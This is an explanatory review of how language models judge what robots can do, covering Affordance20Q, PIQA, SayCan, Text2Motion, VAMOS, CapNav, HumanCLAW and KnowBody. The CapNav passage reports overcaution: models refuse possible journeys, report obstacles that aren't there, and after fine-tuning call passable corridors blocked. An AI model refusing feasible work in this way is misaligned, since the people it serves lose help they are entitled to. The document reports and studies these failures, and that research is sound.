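A player can lose this game by asking unhelpful questions or by failing to see what the answers imply. The difference matters for a robot, because one with a camera and a list of an object's properties may not need to ask anything, but it still has to draw the right conclusion from that information.

Poor questioning is part of the problem. The models got little out of their later turns, and a program that narrows the list beat all of them in fewer than five turns. The human score also partly measures skill at 20 Questions. Around the tenth turn, people tended to choose between the last two or three uses, and some reported that they couldn't think of a question to tell them apart.

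But MiniMax-M2.5 lost the knife game despite having enough evidence, which looks more like a failure of inference. The results for different uses also suggest this. Averaged over all 15 models, the success rate was 55.2% for "conduct heat", which mostly requires finding out that the object is metal. It was 3.8% for "sink in water", which depends on the material, whether the object is hollow and whether it absorbs water. That is well below the 12.5% expected from guessing, so the models were favoring wrong answers, not just running out of questions.

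Jiang and colleagues also tried supplying some of the missing knowledge. They had a language model write rules from databases of everyday facts, such as the rule that an object can pierce if it has a part that is pointed, rigid and thin, and added the rules that matched the eight uses to the tested models' instructions. Success rose by 17.7 points on average when the correct use had a rule, and fell by 25 points when it didn't. Much of this came from the models favouring any use that had a rule, correct or not. The comparison is fairer in games where the correct use and five of the seven wrong ones all had rules, because having a rule was then little help as a clue. In those games, open models still gained 11.8 points and closed models 7.5. This suggests that a lack of physical knowledge, or trouble applying it, accounts for some of the losses.

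Jiang and colleagues also ran 295 of the games as multiple-choice questions with the object's name shown. The models they tested scored between 54.6 and 75.6%, far higher than with the name hidden. The researchers take this as evidence of a recall shortcut. They are probably right in many cases, but showing the name also removes the need to ask questions, and a model given the name "knife" can reason from a knife's properties. A cleaner experiment would give the model the full list of properties and the eight uses, without the object's name or any need to ask questions. If the models then scored as well as people, poor questioning would explain the gap. Jiang and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

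The results show that the models rarely win by identifying the object. When researchers gave four models the transcripts of games those models had won, the models could name the object less than 10% of the time. In another 30 games, the researchers changed the object's properties so that a different use became correct, for instance by making a bladed tool soft and flexible. The four models they tried chose the old answer in 0 to 16.7% of these games. That is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the same models won only 30 to 50% of the games.

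Some of the gap may come from the set-up. The models could use at most 512 tokens per question, which may have been too few for models that normally reason at length first. A game also ended after three rejected questions in a row, and GPT-5 mini lost 36.4% of its games this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 3.4% this way, and leaving those games out raises its score to just 47.5%.

### Do the scores predict performance on other tasks?

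If commonsense tests measure a general ability, a model that does well on them should also do well on other tasks that need that ability. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) checked this for PIQA and three other commonsense tests, along with a revised version of each. They used 23 open models from 2022 to 2024, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models also took eight other tests, on topics such as false beliefs, sarcasm, indirect requests and the order of events. The closest to robotics is TRIP, which requires a model to track physical states and the consequences of actions.

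Gevers and Daelemans ranked the models on each test and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. PIQA's average correlation with the eight further tests was 0.379, the highest of any commonsense test in the study, but a correlation this low isn't much help in choosing a model. On average, a model's rank out of 23 changed by between five and six places from PIQA to another test, and the two top-three lists shared only about one model. A paraphrased version of PIQA had an average correlation of 0.373.

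Even a correlation of this size might only mean that stronger models do better at everything. Gevers and Daelemans therefore adjusted for each model's size, family and scores on tests of grammar, mathematics and science. After these adjustments, no commonsense test had a statistically significant correlation with any of the eight tasks. With only 23 models, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

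The results for TRIP were more favourable when Gevers and Daelemans predicted each model family's scores from the results of the other five families. Model size and the non-commonsense tests explained about 4% of the variation in TRIP accuracy, and adding a combined score from the four original or revised commonsense tests raised this to as much as 45%. However, PIQA was only one part of that combined score, and TRIP, like PIQA, requires a model to choose the physically consistent alternative from written text. The result supports using PIQA to predict performance on similar written tests. None of the eight tasks involves a robot, so whether PIQA predicts how well a model judges a robot's actions remains untested.

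### Judging for a robot

That step is doubtful because Affordance20Q's annotators decided which uses an object supports from its observable properties alone. By their standard, a knife can pierce whether or not anyone can pick it up. Gibson and Şahin both included the agent in their definitions. Leaving it out allows a single answer key for every player, but it also leaves out whatever differs between robots.

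For an engineer choosing a judge, a low score on these tests is therefore more informative than a high one. A model that can't connect a tapered metal part with piercing is likely to misjudge that action for any robot, but even a high-scoring model may recommend the knife to a robot whose gripper can't hold the handle.

A robot whose gripper has only two settings, open and closed, could not carry out either the correct or the wrong answer to PIQA's egg-yolk item. It can squeeze the bottle by closing the gripper, but it drops the bottle when it opens the gripper to release the squeeze. A better gripper would solve that problem, but no gripper can create suction at the yolk if the cap is still on the bottle. Text-based planning tests at least represent facts like whether the cap is on, which the PIQA format does not include.

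## What happened when SayCan combined language scores with a robot's chances of success?

A vacuum cleaner is a reasonable suggestion for a spilled drink if you know nothing about the robot. In 2022, Ahn and colleagues at Google tried to correct such suggestions with evidence about the robot. Ichter and Hausman (2022), two members of the team, explained in *Towards Helpful Robots* that robots at the time could carry out only very short commands, such as "Pick up an apple". The new system, SayCan, combined such commands into longer tasks. When a person reported a spill, it selected commands to find a sponge, pick it up and bring it to the person.

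SayCan chooses one skill at a time. It multiplies the probability that a language model, PaLM, assigns to the phrase naming each skill by the robot's current chance of success with that skill. It runs the skill with the highest product, adds the skill's name to the text and repeats the process until "done" has the highest product.

### Why multiply?

Write i for the instruction, s for the present state and ℓ for the phrase that names a skill. The robot either succeeds at the skill or fails, so the probability that trying it brings the task forward is

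P(progress | i, s, ℓ) = P(success | s, ℓ) × P(progress | success, i, ℓ) + P(failure | s, ℓ) × P(progress | failure, i, ℓ)

Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress, which removes the second half. They also assume that a successful skill makes progress with probability p(ℓ | i), the probability PaLM gives to the phrase after the instruction. That leaves

score(ℓ) = p(ℓ | i) × P(success | s, ℓ)

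Both assumptions are simplifications. A failed attempt can do harm, for example if the gripper knocks over a second drink. And p(ℓ | i) is the probability of a phrase, so it is sensitive to wording. Ahn and colleagues noticed that a misspelling in a skill's name, or "a" instead of "an", could distort the scores.

The language model, PaLM, received the instruction and the steps so far but no image, so the current scene could affect the choice of action only through the robot's chance of success.

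Suppose somebody asks for an apple and the robot is already holding one. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Skill | Language score | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an apple | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Bring it to you | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.108 |
| Put down the apple | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| Done | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

Using the language scores alone, the robot would go to find an apple. Multiplying each score by the skill's chance of success reduces the first two skills to nearly zero, leaving "bring it to you" with the highest product. But the chance of success doesn't indicate which of the remaining skills the person wants. If the language score for "bring it to you" had been 0.04, its product would have been 0.036, and the robot would have put the apple down where it stood.

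SayCan therefore has two separate constraints, the list of skills and the chance of success. In the spill example, the list ruled out vacuuming because the robot had no skill called "vacuum the floor". The chance of success would matter if the robot could use a vacuum cleaner but the room didn't have one.

### Where the chances of success came from

In principle, each skill has its own value function, but in the main experiments only the picking skill had a learned one. Ahn and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with the simulated images altered to look more like the real kitchen. The function's raw output ranged from about 0.2 when a pick was impossible to 0.5 when it succeeded, so they rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, which turned a raw value of 0.35 into 0.5.

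When the robot picked up objects, the value function also estimated one policy's chances of success while the robot ran another. The second policy had learned by imitating people who steered robots by remote control, and it succeeded more often than the first.

The other feasibility scores were simpler. The score for going to a place depended on distance. Putting something down always got 1.0, because the researchers found that PaLM's scores already favored placing an object only after picking it up. "Done" got 0.1, so that the robot would stop if nothing else was feasible. The system also lowered the scores of skills the robot had just completed.

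These shortcuts affect what SayCan's results can show, though they don't make the system worse. SayCan tested a mixture of one learned value function and several hand-written rules, and the products of its language and feasibility scores are not calibrated probabilities.

### The 101 instructions

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan in an office kitchen and in a mock kitchen built to match it, with 15 objects and 5 known locations. They wrote or collected 101 instructions in seven groups. Three people judged each plan, and it counted as a success if at least two agreed that it would fulfill the instruction. A plan could count as a success even if the robot failed to carry it out.

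The researchers compared the full SayCan system with two alternatives. One used the same list of skills but chose by language score alone. In the other, PaLM wrote a plan freely and a program replaced each step with the most similar skill on the list. This was roughly the method Huang and colleagues had proposed earlier that year. The table gives planning success in the mock kitchen.

| Instructions | Number | With chance of success | Language score only | Free plan, matched to list |
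|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skills ("Let go of the coke can") | 15 | 100% | 73% | 87% |
| Abstract nouns ("Bring me a fruit") | 15 | 67% | 53% | 53% |
| Abstract verbs ("Restock the rice chips on the far counter") | 15 | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| Structured commands ("Move the rice chips to the far counter") | 15 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| State of robot and scene | 11 | 64% | 18% | 36% |
| Crowd-sourced requests | 15 | 87% | 67% | 80% |
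| Long tasks | 15 | 73% | 67% | 60% |
| All | 101 | 84% | 67% | 74% |

Adding the robot's chance of success raised the number of correct plans from 68 to 85. The biggest gain was on the 11 instructions about the state of the robot and scene, where the number of correct plans rose from two to seven. Several of these instructions repeat a request from different starting points. For instance, the robot has to put a coke can on the far counter when it starts with the person, at the table, at the table holding the can, or at the far counter holding the can.

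PaLM had no way to tell these situations apart. Most of the worked examples in its prompt also begin with finding the object, which probably raised PaLM's score for "find a coke can" as a first step even when the robot was already holding one. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that a separate estimate of feasibility adds information that text lacks, although it rests on five instructions.

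Adding the robot's chance of success to the language scores made no difference on structured commands. These commands spell out most of the steps, so a model that follows the wording will usually produce a workable plan.

Letting the language model write plans freely and then matching them to skills on a list worked better than choosing from the same list by language score alone, 74% against 67%. Scoring fixed phrases may therefore have made SayCan somewhat less accurate. Ahn and colleagues couldn't combine the freely written plans with chances of success, because the matching step didn't give them a language score for each skill.

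Results with a different language model support the same conclusion as the 11 instructions. SayCan planned 70% of all instructions correctly with FLAN, a smaller model from 2021, and 84% with PaLM. On instructions about the state of the robot and scene, both versions scored 64%. When the two models wrote plans freely, without the robot's chances of success, PaLM got 36% of these instructions right and FLAN got none. A better language model helped with most requests, but on these the robot's estimates seem to have made up for a weaker model.

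### Good plans, failed actions

The robot carried out 74% of the instructions in the mock kitchen, where it had learned its skills, and 60% in the real one. The share of correct plans fell only from 84% to 81%. The gap between planning and execution was widest for structured commands. In the real kitchen, the plans were correct for 93% of these commands, but the robot completed only 47% of them.

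The problem is even clearer with drawers. Ahn and colleagues left them out of the main experiment because the robot didn't open them reliably enough. When they added drawer skills later, their rule for the chance of success treated all of these skills as possible if the robot was next to the drawer. SayCan planned all 21 requests correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them. It often failed to open the drawer wide enough or close it fully, and a rule based on position can't detect those failures.

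The full system still did far better than a robot without a language model. The trained policy completed none of the 101 instructions when Ahn and colleagues gave them to it directly. It completed 9% when they matched each instruction to the nearest command it knew. People judged more of the plans to be correct when the system used the chance of success as well as the language scores. But Ahn and colleagues didn't run the robot with language scores alone, so the experiment doesn't show how many failed actions this prevented.

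Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the estimates of the chances of success. PaLM often stopped too early on long tasks, for instance after bringing one of two objects, and it had trouble with requests such as "a snack that isn't an apple". Most failures on the 11 state-dependent instructions happened because the system misestimated the chances of success. If a skill failed despite a high score, SayCan could not easily notice and recover.

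### Checking a whole sequence

SayCan's other main limit is that it scores each skill alone. A feasible action can still make the next one fail. *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to put an out-of-reach blue box on a rack. The robot can pick up a hook, pull the box closer, and then pick up the box, but the pull works only if it has grasped the hook in a suitable place.

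Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot has a 0.99 chance of grasping the hook in the middle, but then only a 0.30 chance of pulling successfully. If it grasps near the end, the chances are 0.90 and 0.85. A system that scores only the next step chooses the middle, even though the chance of completing both steps is 0.99 × 0.30 ≈ 0.30 from the middle and 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.77 from near the end.

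Text2Motion makes this comparison for the whole plan before the robot moves. Write aₜ for the way the robot performs step t, such as where it grasps or how far it pulls, and Qₜ for the learned chance that the step succeeds. The chance that the whole plan works is then roughly

P(all steps succeed) ≈ Q₁(s₁, a₁) × Q₂(s₂, a₂) × … × Q_H(s_H, a_H)

Only s₁ is the real scene. Learned models predict where the objects will be after each step, and a search program looks for the grasps, placements and distances that maximize the product.

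The language model, one of two OpenAI models from 2022, first turns the instruction into conditions that a program can check, such as two boxes being on the rack. It then proposes five complete plans. If none of them reaches the goal in the predicted scenes, the system multiplies each possible next step's language score by its feasibility, uses the result to choose one step to add, and tries again from there.

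Lin and colleagues tested this on six simulated tabletop tasks, with ten random arrangements of each. Text2Motion succeeded 82% of the time and earlier methods 13%. The team's version of SayCan never succeeded more than 20% of the time on the long tasks, although it completed 50 to 80% of the intermediate goals before one of its earlier choices blocked further progress. The researchers designed the tasks so that this could happen, and their version of SayCan considered only five skills at each step to save time, so these figures don't show how often the problem would arise in an ordinary kitchen.

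Three of the tasks show how plausible plans can differ from feasible ones. The scene description listed the boxes but not which ones were out of reach, so the language model couldn't know whether the robot needed the hook. When the language model wrote complete plans without the feasibility estimates, the system found no workable plan 80% of the time. When those estimates guided each step, the system found a plan more than 90% of the time and completed 40 to 60% of the tasks.

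Lin and colleagues also had trouble with multiplying the scores, partly because the learned chances of success could be wildly wrong for actions outside the training data. For example, the language model sometimes proposed picking up the table, and the pick skill, which had not been trained on this, could give it a high score. They trained eight copies of each success estimator and rejected any action for which the copies' estimates differed too much.

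The other problem was that the language scores outweighed the feasibility scores. A phrase with a slightly lower log-probability lost even when the robot was much more likely to succeed at it. Lin and colleagues softened the language scores with a coefficient of 0.3. If this multiplies the log-probabilities, as is usual, it reduces a tenfold difference in probability between two phrases to a twofold one (10^0.3 ≈ 2). This worked, but the derivation gives no reason for 0.3, so they chose the weight of plausibility against feasibility by trial.

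Text2Motion needs the exact position of every relevant object and a million simulated attempts for each of its four skills. That is manageable for boxes on a table but would be a lot of work for a home.

### What newer systems have kept and dropped

Most later systems still use one model to plan and a separate policy to move the robot, but many have dropped the fixed list of skills. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that SayCan can't do a task that requires a skill missing from its library. The planner now often writes its own short commands for a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction into robot movements and will try to act on almost any wording.

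Free commands give the planner more freedom but remove the guarantee that every phrase names something the robot has practised. *TouchWorld* (2026) notes that the planner can then fail by choosing the wrong step for the scene, or by choosing the right step when the policy never learned it. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) defines the set of short, concrete commands that a policy can carry out reliably, but nobody has a written list of them.

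Many systems have also dropped the separate estimate of the chance of success. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a design common to several current systems. The planner writes a command, and the policy acts on it until a timer or a success detector returns control to the planner. No part of this loop scores a command's feasibility beforehand. In their own version, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues only prompt the planner, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to consider what the policy can do.

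Unlike SayCan, some systems have the language model itself judge whether an action will succeed, now with the help of images. A prompt in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) tells the model to estimate the probability of success from the available skills and the scene. In *CycleVLA* (2026), a vision-language model looks at two camera views when a step is about 90% complete and predicts whether it will succeed.

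Shah, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested GPT-5-mini as a planner for a robot arm on three tasks: stacking objects, emptying bowls, and clearing a table by putting objects on top of one another. The planner was given a view of the scene and the kinds of commands the robot's policy accepted, but it had to guess when they would work. When it wrote a new plan for each attempt without learning from the last one, it almost never succeeded. It often tried to stack three small blocks when larger cans and a plate would have been easier, and it sometimes told the robot to move a sponge that was too wide for its gripper.

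Shah and colleagues then had the model review each failed attempt, describe what the robot had done instead and suggest why. The success rate rose steadily over five attempts as these notes accumulated. From a single failure, the model concluded that the gripper couldn't grasp the sponge because of its size, the kind of fact a value function would have learned from many trials. The tasks were chosen to require this kind of learning, so their results overstate how often a first plan fails in general.

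The notes weren't always right. When the robot lacked the precision to stack one block on another, the model sometimes attributed the failure to the wording and specified that the block should go "directly on top of the center". The problem from Text2Motion also came back. In one attempt, the robot put a cylinder on the sponge, then successfully put an egg there but knocked the cylinder off. The model described this correctly but had trouble using it in its next plan.

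Hu and colleagues found that such notes help when they come from earlier episodes. After ten attempts at a task, a model wrote two or three bullet points summarizing what the policy could do. With this summary, the success rate on long simulated tasks rose from 52% to 60%. Summaries of the current episode made little difference or did harm.

Some newer systems still score feasibility separately. In Guaman Castro, Rajagopal and colleagues' *VAMOS* (2025), a vision-language model proposes several paths for a robot, drawn on its camera image. A small model trained in simulation for that robot then estimates the robot's chance of getting past each point. The path's score is the lowest of these estimates, since one impassable point blocks the path. The same vision-language model can therefore be used for a legged robot that climbs stairs and a wheeled one that can't, by replacing only the small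 model.

VAMOS chooses among the planner's proposed paths by this feasibility score alone, without multiplying it by the planner's own probability for each path. A high probability therefore can't make up for a flight of stairs the robot can't climb. Guaman Castro and colleagues report that rejecting infeasible paths tripled one robot's success rate. The training data was fairly easy to get, because a simulator can generate unlimited terrain and record whether the robot gets across. Grasping and opening things depend on friction, weight and small differences in shape, which are harder to simulate. This may be part of why robot arms more often rely on the planner's guess.

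## Do models assume a human body when they judge what a robot can do?

GPT-5-mini generated an instruction for a robot to move a sponge that was too wide for the robot's gripper. Most people could have followed the same instruction easily. The model may have answered as if the robot had human hands, or it may not have compared the sponge with any hand or gripper. Both explanations predict the same mistake, so they are easy to confuse.

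According to the human-default hypothesis, a model applies what it has learned about human bodies unless something makes it do otherwise. If so, it should tend to approve actions that a person could do but the robot can't, such as climbing a step, and to overlook actions that only the robot can do, such as driving under a sofa. It should also judge accurately when the body is human.

The missing-body hypothesis is that the model has no usable account of any body. If so, it doesn't track the body's width, position or points of contact, and it should have trouble with a human-shaped body too. Both hypotheses could be partly true, since a model could learn that people sit on chairs without tracking whether there is a chair behind a particular person.

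### A boundary at human size

In *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked 528 people which of 24 everyday objects they could grasp, sit on, throw or use for 11 other actions. For each object, the researchers recorded the percentage of people who chose each action; 88% said they could grasp a hammer, for example. They then compared these 14 percentages between objects of neighbouring sizes.

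Neighbouring size groups of objects had similar uses, except between the groups averaging 77 and 146 centimetres, where similarity dropped to about zero. Human body size falls roughly in this range. People mostly chose hand actions for the smaller objects and sitting or standing for the larger ones.

To check that body size caused the drop, Feng and colleagues asked another 100 people to imagine being as small as a cat or as large as an elephant. The boundary moved to smaller objects for the cat and larger ones for the elephant, although the shift for the elephant wasn't statistically significant.

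The researchers also asked four language models the question, using words instead of pictures. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed a drop at the same place as people did, but it was smaller, and only GPT-4's was statistically significant (p = 0.046). BERT and GPT-2 showed no clear boundary. These older models had to fill in a blank, while the newer ones answered a direct question, so the format may explain some of the difference.

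Feng and colleagues suggest that the newer models may have inherited a kind of virtual human body from text. The result fits a human default, but a weak one. "Which objects are sit-able?" doesn't say who will be sitting, and an English speaker would assume a person, so the human answer is a correct reading of the question. Telling GPT-4 that it is the size of a cat would be more informative, but the researchers gave that instruction only to people.

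### Changing the body in the question

Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CapNav*, kept the building and the destination the same and changed the body. They used 473 journeys through 45 scanned indoor spaces. A model received a video tour, a list of places and a description of one of five bodies:

- an adult with no motor disability
- a wheelchair user
- a humanoid robot that can't use stairs and needs 0.9 metres of clearance
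- a sweeping robot
- a four-legged robot that can climb stairs but can't operate doors or lifts

The model had to decide whether that body could make the journey, propose a route, and explain any refusal. Su and colleagues tested 13 models in November 2025. The average score was 57.83 out of 100 for the adult and 39.12 for the humanoid.

This looks like a human default, but the score would also fall for a model that paid no attention to bodies. The adult could make every journey, while the humanoid could make only 22% of them. A quarter of the score is a measure of the yes-or-no verdicts called F1:

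F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of possible journeys that it accepts. A model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 1 for the adult and 2 × 0.22 × 1 / 1.22 ≈ 0.36 for the humanoid. Another quarter of the score measures how much of a proposed route the body can get through, and the humanoid could pass only 43% of the connections between places. Together, these two effects would lower the model's score by about 30 points. The tested models' scores fell by 19 points on average, so the average drop is weak evidence about which body they assumed.

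The four-legged robot is a better test because it could make 97% of the journeys, so a model that treated it as a person would have scored almost the same for both. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 85.96 for the person to 61.21 for the robot, and GPT-5 Pro's fell from 82.85 to 61.74. These models almost certainly responded to the robot's description, and probably refused some journeys that were possible. The number of wrong refusals may be small, because another quarter of the score depends on the reasons for refusing. InternVL3.5 8B, a small open model, scored about 51 for both bodies.

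Su and colleagues also sorted the errors in 1,500 answers. Only 10 answers contradicted the description of the body, all from smaller open models. In 191, the model overlooked a size limit, such as a narrow door. In 418, it reported an obstacle that wasn't there, and in 659 the route itself was wrong, for example because it joined places that aren't next to each other.

The models seldom missed that a wheelchair can't climb stairs. They had much more trouble judging whether a body 0.9 metres wide would fit through a doorway in the video. The prompt gave the body's width but not the doorway's, so the failure has as much to do with measuring buildings as with understanding bodies. When Su and colleagues trained one model further on similar tasks, its score rose from 45.26 to 55.18, but it began to call passable corridors blocked. It seems to have become more cautious about narrow spaces without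 learning to measure them.

*NaviTrace* (2025) had eight models draw a path on an image for a person, a legged robot, a wheeled robot or a bicycle. The models did worse than people, mainly because they were poor at locating the goal and relating the path to the scene.

Some evidence suggests that models have a human bias when they interpret images. In *ENACT*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models shuffled camera images from a simulated robot's household tasks and asked them to put the images in the order that matched a list of actions, or, in a second version, to order the actions instead. The models did better with right-handed actions than left-handed ones, and GPT-5 mini did much worse when the camera's position or lens differed from a human eye's. This bias could affect a robot with a camera near the floor, but the results concern what a model recognizes, not how it judges what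 the robot can do.

In *Robobench* (2025), models often misidentified the type of robot whose camera view they were given. The best score for understanding a robot's view was 53.62, by Claude Opus 4.7. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.28 on questions about what objects can be used for, given their properties.

### Out of reach

A photograph of a cup on a table doesn't show whether a particular robot arm can reach it. In *PhysVLM*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,300 questions about reach for six robot arms, two real and four simulated. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 57.0 out of 100, and Claude 3.5 scored 56.4. The paper reports a score for each arm, but not how often a model changed its answer about the same object when the arm changed. The scores therefore show that the models judged reach poorly, but not that they assumed human reach.

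GPT-4o's plans succeeded 75.9% of the time when every object was within reach, but only 35.8% when some weren't and the plan had to include a step moving the robot closer. A model that assumed a human body would leave out that step, because people are rarely told to step forward before picking up a cup, but so would a model that ignored reach altogether.

Zhou and colleagues' solution is to calculate the reach outside the model. Each joint of an arm rotates and shifts everything beyond it, which a program can represent as a matrix T that depends on the joint's angle θ. Multiplying the matrices gives the position of the gripper:

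p = T₁(θ₁) × T₂(θ₂) × … × Tₙ(θₙ) × p₀

Here p₀ is a fixed point on the gripper. The program tries many combinations of angles within the joints' limits and stores the resulting positions in a three-dimensional grid. It then looks up each point from the robot's depth camera in this grid and greys out the parts of the image that the arm can't reach. The model receives this map along with the photograph, so it only has to check whether the cup is in a grey area and needs no other information about the arm.

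Adding the map raised GPT-4o's score only from 57.0 to 61.3. Zhou and colleagues also trained a small model, PhysVLM, to read the maps, and it scored 71.0. On the two real arms, which weren't among the simulated arms used in training, GPT-4o with a map did slightly better than PhysVLM. When some objects were out of reach, PhysVLM's plans succeeded 48.4% of the time. Since the map already shows what the arm can reach, many of the remaining errors must come from reading the map or using it in a plan.

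### Steering a human-shaped body

If the main problem were that models assume a human body, they should do well with a human-shaped one. In *HumanCLAW*, Siyao, Gu and colleagues (2026) had nine models steer such a body through simulated houses. Every half second, the model received an image from the body's viewpoint and a written record of its recent steps. It chose one of eight small actions, such as walking, turning or sitting, and specified the distance, angle or height.

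A separate program turned each choice into a full-body movement. Walls could block the body, and the body could knock things over, but it couldn't lose its balance. Walks and turns averaged 97 to 99% of the requested distance or angle, though stairs were less accurate. When an episode failed, the cause was therefore almost always the choice of action rather than motor control.

In each of the 1,218 episodes, the model had to find a type of object, such as a plant or a bed, and go to it. In the 597 episodes with a bed, couch or toilet, it also had to sit down. The object counted as found if it was visible and the model mentioned it, and as reached if the body stopped within 20 centimetres. The third column covers only the sitting episodes.

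| Model | Found | Reached | Sat on it | Steps with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 64.9% | 42.4% | 16.8% | 39.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.1% | 28.7% | 11.1% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 58.5% | 21.6% | 3.5% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 13.9% | 3.4% | 43.4% |
| Claude 4.8 | 32.6% | 8.6% | 1.5% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 51.0% | 20.9% | 0.2% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 37.8% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 34.5% |
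| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 44.6% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 46.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 51.2% |

The best model completed the whole task in only 16.8% of the sitting episodes. Collisions happened on 34.5 to 51.2% of steps, mostly with the legs and feet, seldom with the head. Qwen3.5 27B had the lowest collision rate partly because it hardly moved, so a low rate isn't always a good sign.

The models had more trouble reaching the object than recognizing it. The object came into Gemini 3.1's view in 69.9% of episodes, and the model mentioned it in 64.9%. Across all nine models, the body failed to reach the object in 3,706 of the 5,473 episodes in which the model had found it. Siyao and colleagues used fixed rules to assign each failure a cause from the recorded positions and actions. They traced 34% to a lack of body awareness. In 20% of all failures, the body had arrived but the model kept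 moving it, and in 14%, the body was stuck against an obstacle while the model kept ordering it forward.

In another 30% of the failures, the model stopped too far away and signalled arrival. Relaxing the strict 20-centimetre limit to one metre raised Gemini 3.1's success rate only from 42.4% to 52.5%, and GPT-5.5's from 13.9% to 15.5%.

The models did even worse at sitting down. They brought the body to the seat 726 times, and 513 of those attempts still failed. In 81% of these failures, the model tried to sit but put the body in the wrong place. Most often it lowered the body where there was no seat. Sometimes it sat on the wrong thing, or sat correctly and then moved off.

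A human default can't explain these results, because the body was human-shaped. The results support the missing-body hypothesis, at least on position and contact. They don't show whether the same models would overestimate a robot with one arm, since every episode used the same kind of body.

The models also received no signals about the body's posture or contact, which people depend on, so they had to work out from the camera alone whether a leg was touching a table. Siyao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have lacked information rather than ability. A useful comparison would be with people steering the same body through the same camera, without any sense of touch.

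One of their experiments suggests that the camera image contains more information than the models normally use. Before certain actions, the system used a separate short prompt to check the current view, for example to see whether the seat would be directly behind the body after a turn. On a set of 100 episodes, Gemma 4 31B reached the object 27% of the time with these checks but only 2% without them, and without them it never sat down. Body awareness therefore depends partly on whether the right checks are built into the system.

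### Supplying the body from outside

Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Body*, went further and gave a model a description of the robot's body that it could consult and that the system could correct. They used GPT-6 to control a real arm with a two-fingered gripper. Their example of the problem is writing with a pen. The model tells the arm where to put its end, but the ink comes out at the tip of the pen. If x is where the tip should be, R is the orientation of the end of the arm, and r is the offset from there to the tip, the model has to command the position

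p = x − R × r

Suppose the pen points straight down and its tip is 12 centimetres below the commanded point. To touch paper at height zero, the arm must move that point to a height of 12 centimetres. If the pen slips up by one centimetre, the same command leaves the tip one centimetre above the paper. The arm then writes nothing, however much the model knows about handwriting.

The system, KnowBody, stores such offsets, along with how the camera image shifts as the arm moves and which paths the joints allow. It starts from a recording of one unrelated task, putting bread in a basket. When later measurements contradict what it has stored, the system tests a correction on new evidence before adopting it. It also rechecks earlier lessons that relied on the old value. For example, a lesson about how close the fingers must be to push an apple is wrong if the system had the wrong finger length.

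Lou and colleagues compared KnowBody with the same model in OpenAI's standard Codex agent program, over 32 trials.

| Task | With KnowBody | Standard program |
|---|---|---|
| Put a toy duck in a box | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Push an apple onto paper | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Write a digit | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Pour water into a bottle | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| All | 12 of 16 (75%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |

The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but four trials per task are too few to show which tasks benefit most. KnowBody also checks outcomes separately and manages the model's record of past events differently, so the body description may not explain the whole difference. The researchers turned off corrections between trials for this comparison. When they turned them on in a second experiment, the model needed 29 to 53% fewer decisions for its fifth success at a task than for its first.

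The result is still relevant to the model's lack of a body. GPT-6's weights stayed the same throughout, so the system around it could supply much of whatever it lacked.

Another approach is to keep the model from making judgments about the robot's body. *Embodied Zero-Shot Task Planning via Hardware-Aware LLM-VLM Integration for Grounded Robotic Manipulation* (Tankersley, Amiri Golilarz and Korivand, 2026) lets GPT-5 mini name the object to move, where it should go, a preferred direction of approach and anything to avoid. The system rejects any plan that contains coordinates, gripper widths or a claim of success. Ordinary programs then work out reach, grasp and collisions from the robot's dimensions and a depth camera. If the model lists a cup as something to avoid, a program calculates how much room the gripper needs around it.

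This "hardware-aware" system completed 37 of 40 simulated trials, against 4 of 40 for a simpler version. The simpler version had the same programs for reach and collisions and lacked only a second model, Qwen3-VL 8B, which helped identify objects and check results. The experiment therefore shows that the visual help mattered, but it doesn't show how much the robot's dimensions mattered.

VAMOS, which uses a separate feasibility model for each robot, allows a cleaner comparison. On a course with a staircase beside a ramp, Guaman Castro and colleagues found that adding this model alone raised a wheeled robot's success rate from 60% to 90%, while a legged robot succeeded every time with or without it.

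Separate programs like these can reject a bad plan whichever hypothesis about the model is right, but only if the plan breaks a limit that an engineer has measured or a simulator can reproduce. They help less with requests that need a sensor or tool the robot doesn't have, like many of the 1,067 "missing capability" instructions in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), unless the model or another part of the system detects what is missing.

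## Do models notice when an instruction cannot be carried out?

A robot with only a camera and a gripper can't tell whether an orange smells bad. If someone asks it to find out, it should say so. Researchers call it abstention when a robot declines to act, or asks for clarification, because it can't properly carry out an instruction.

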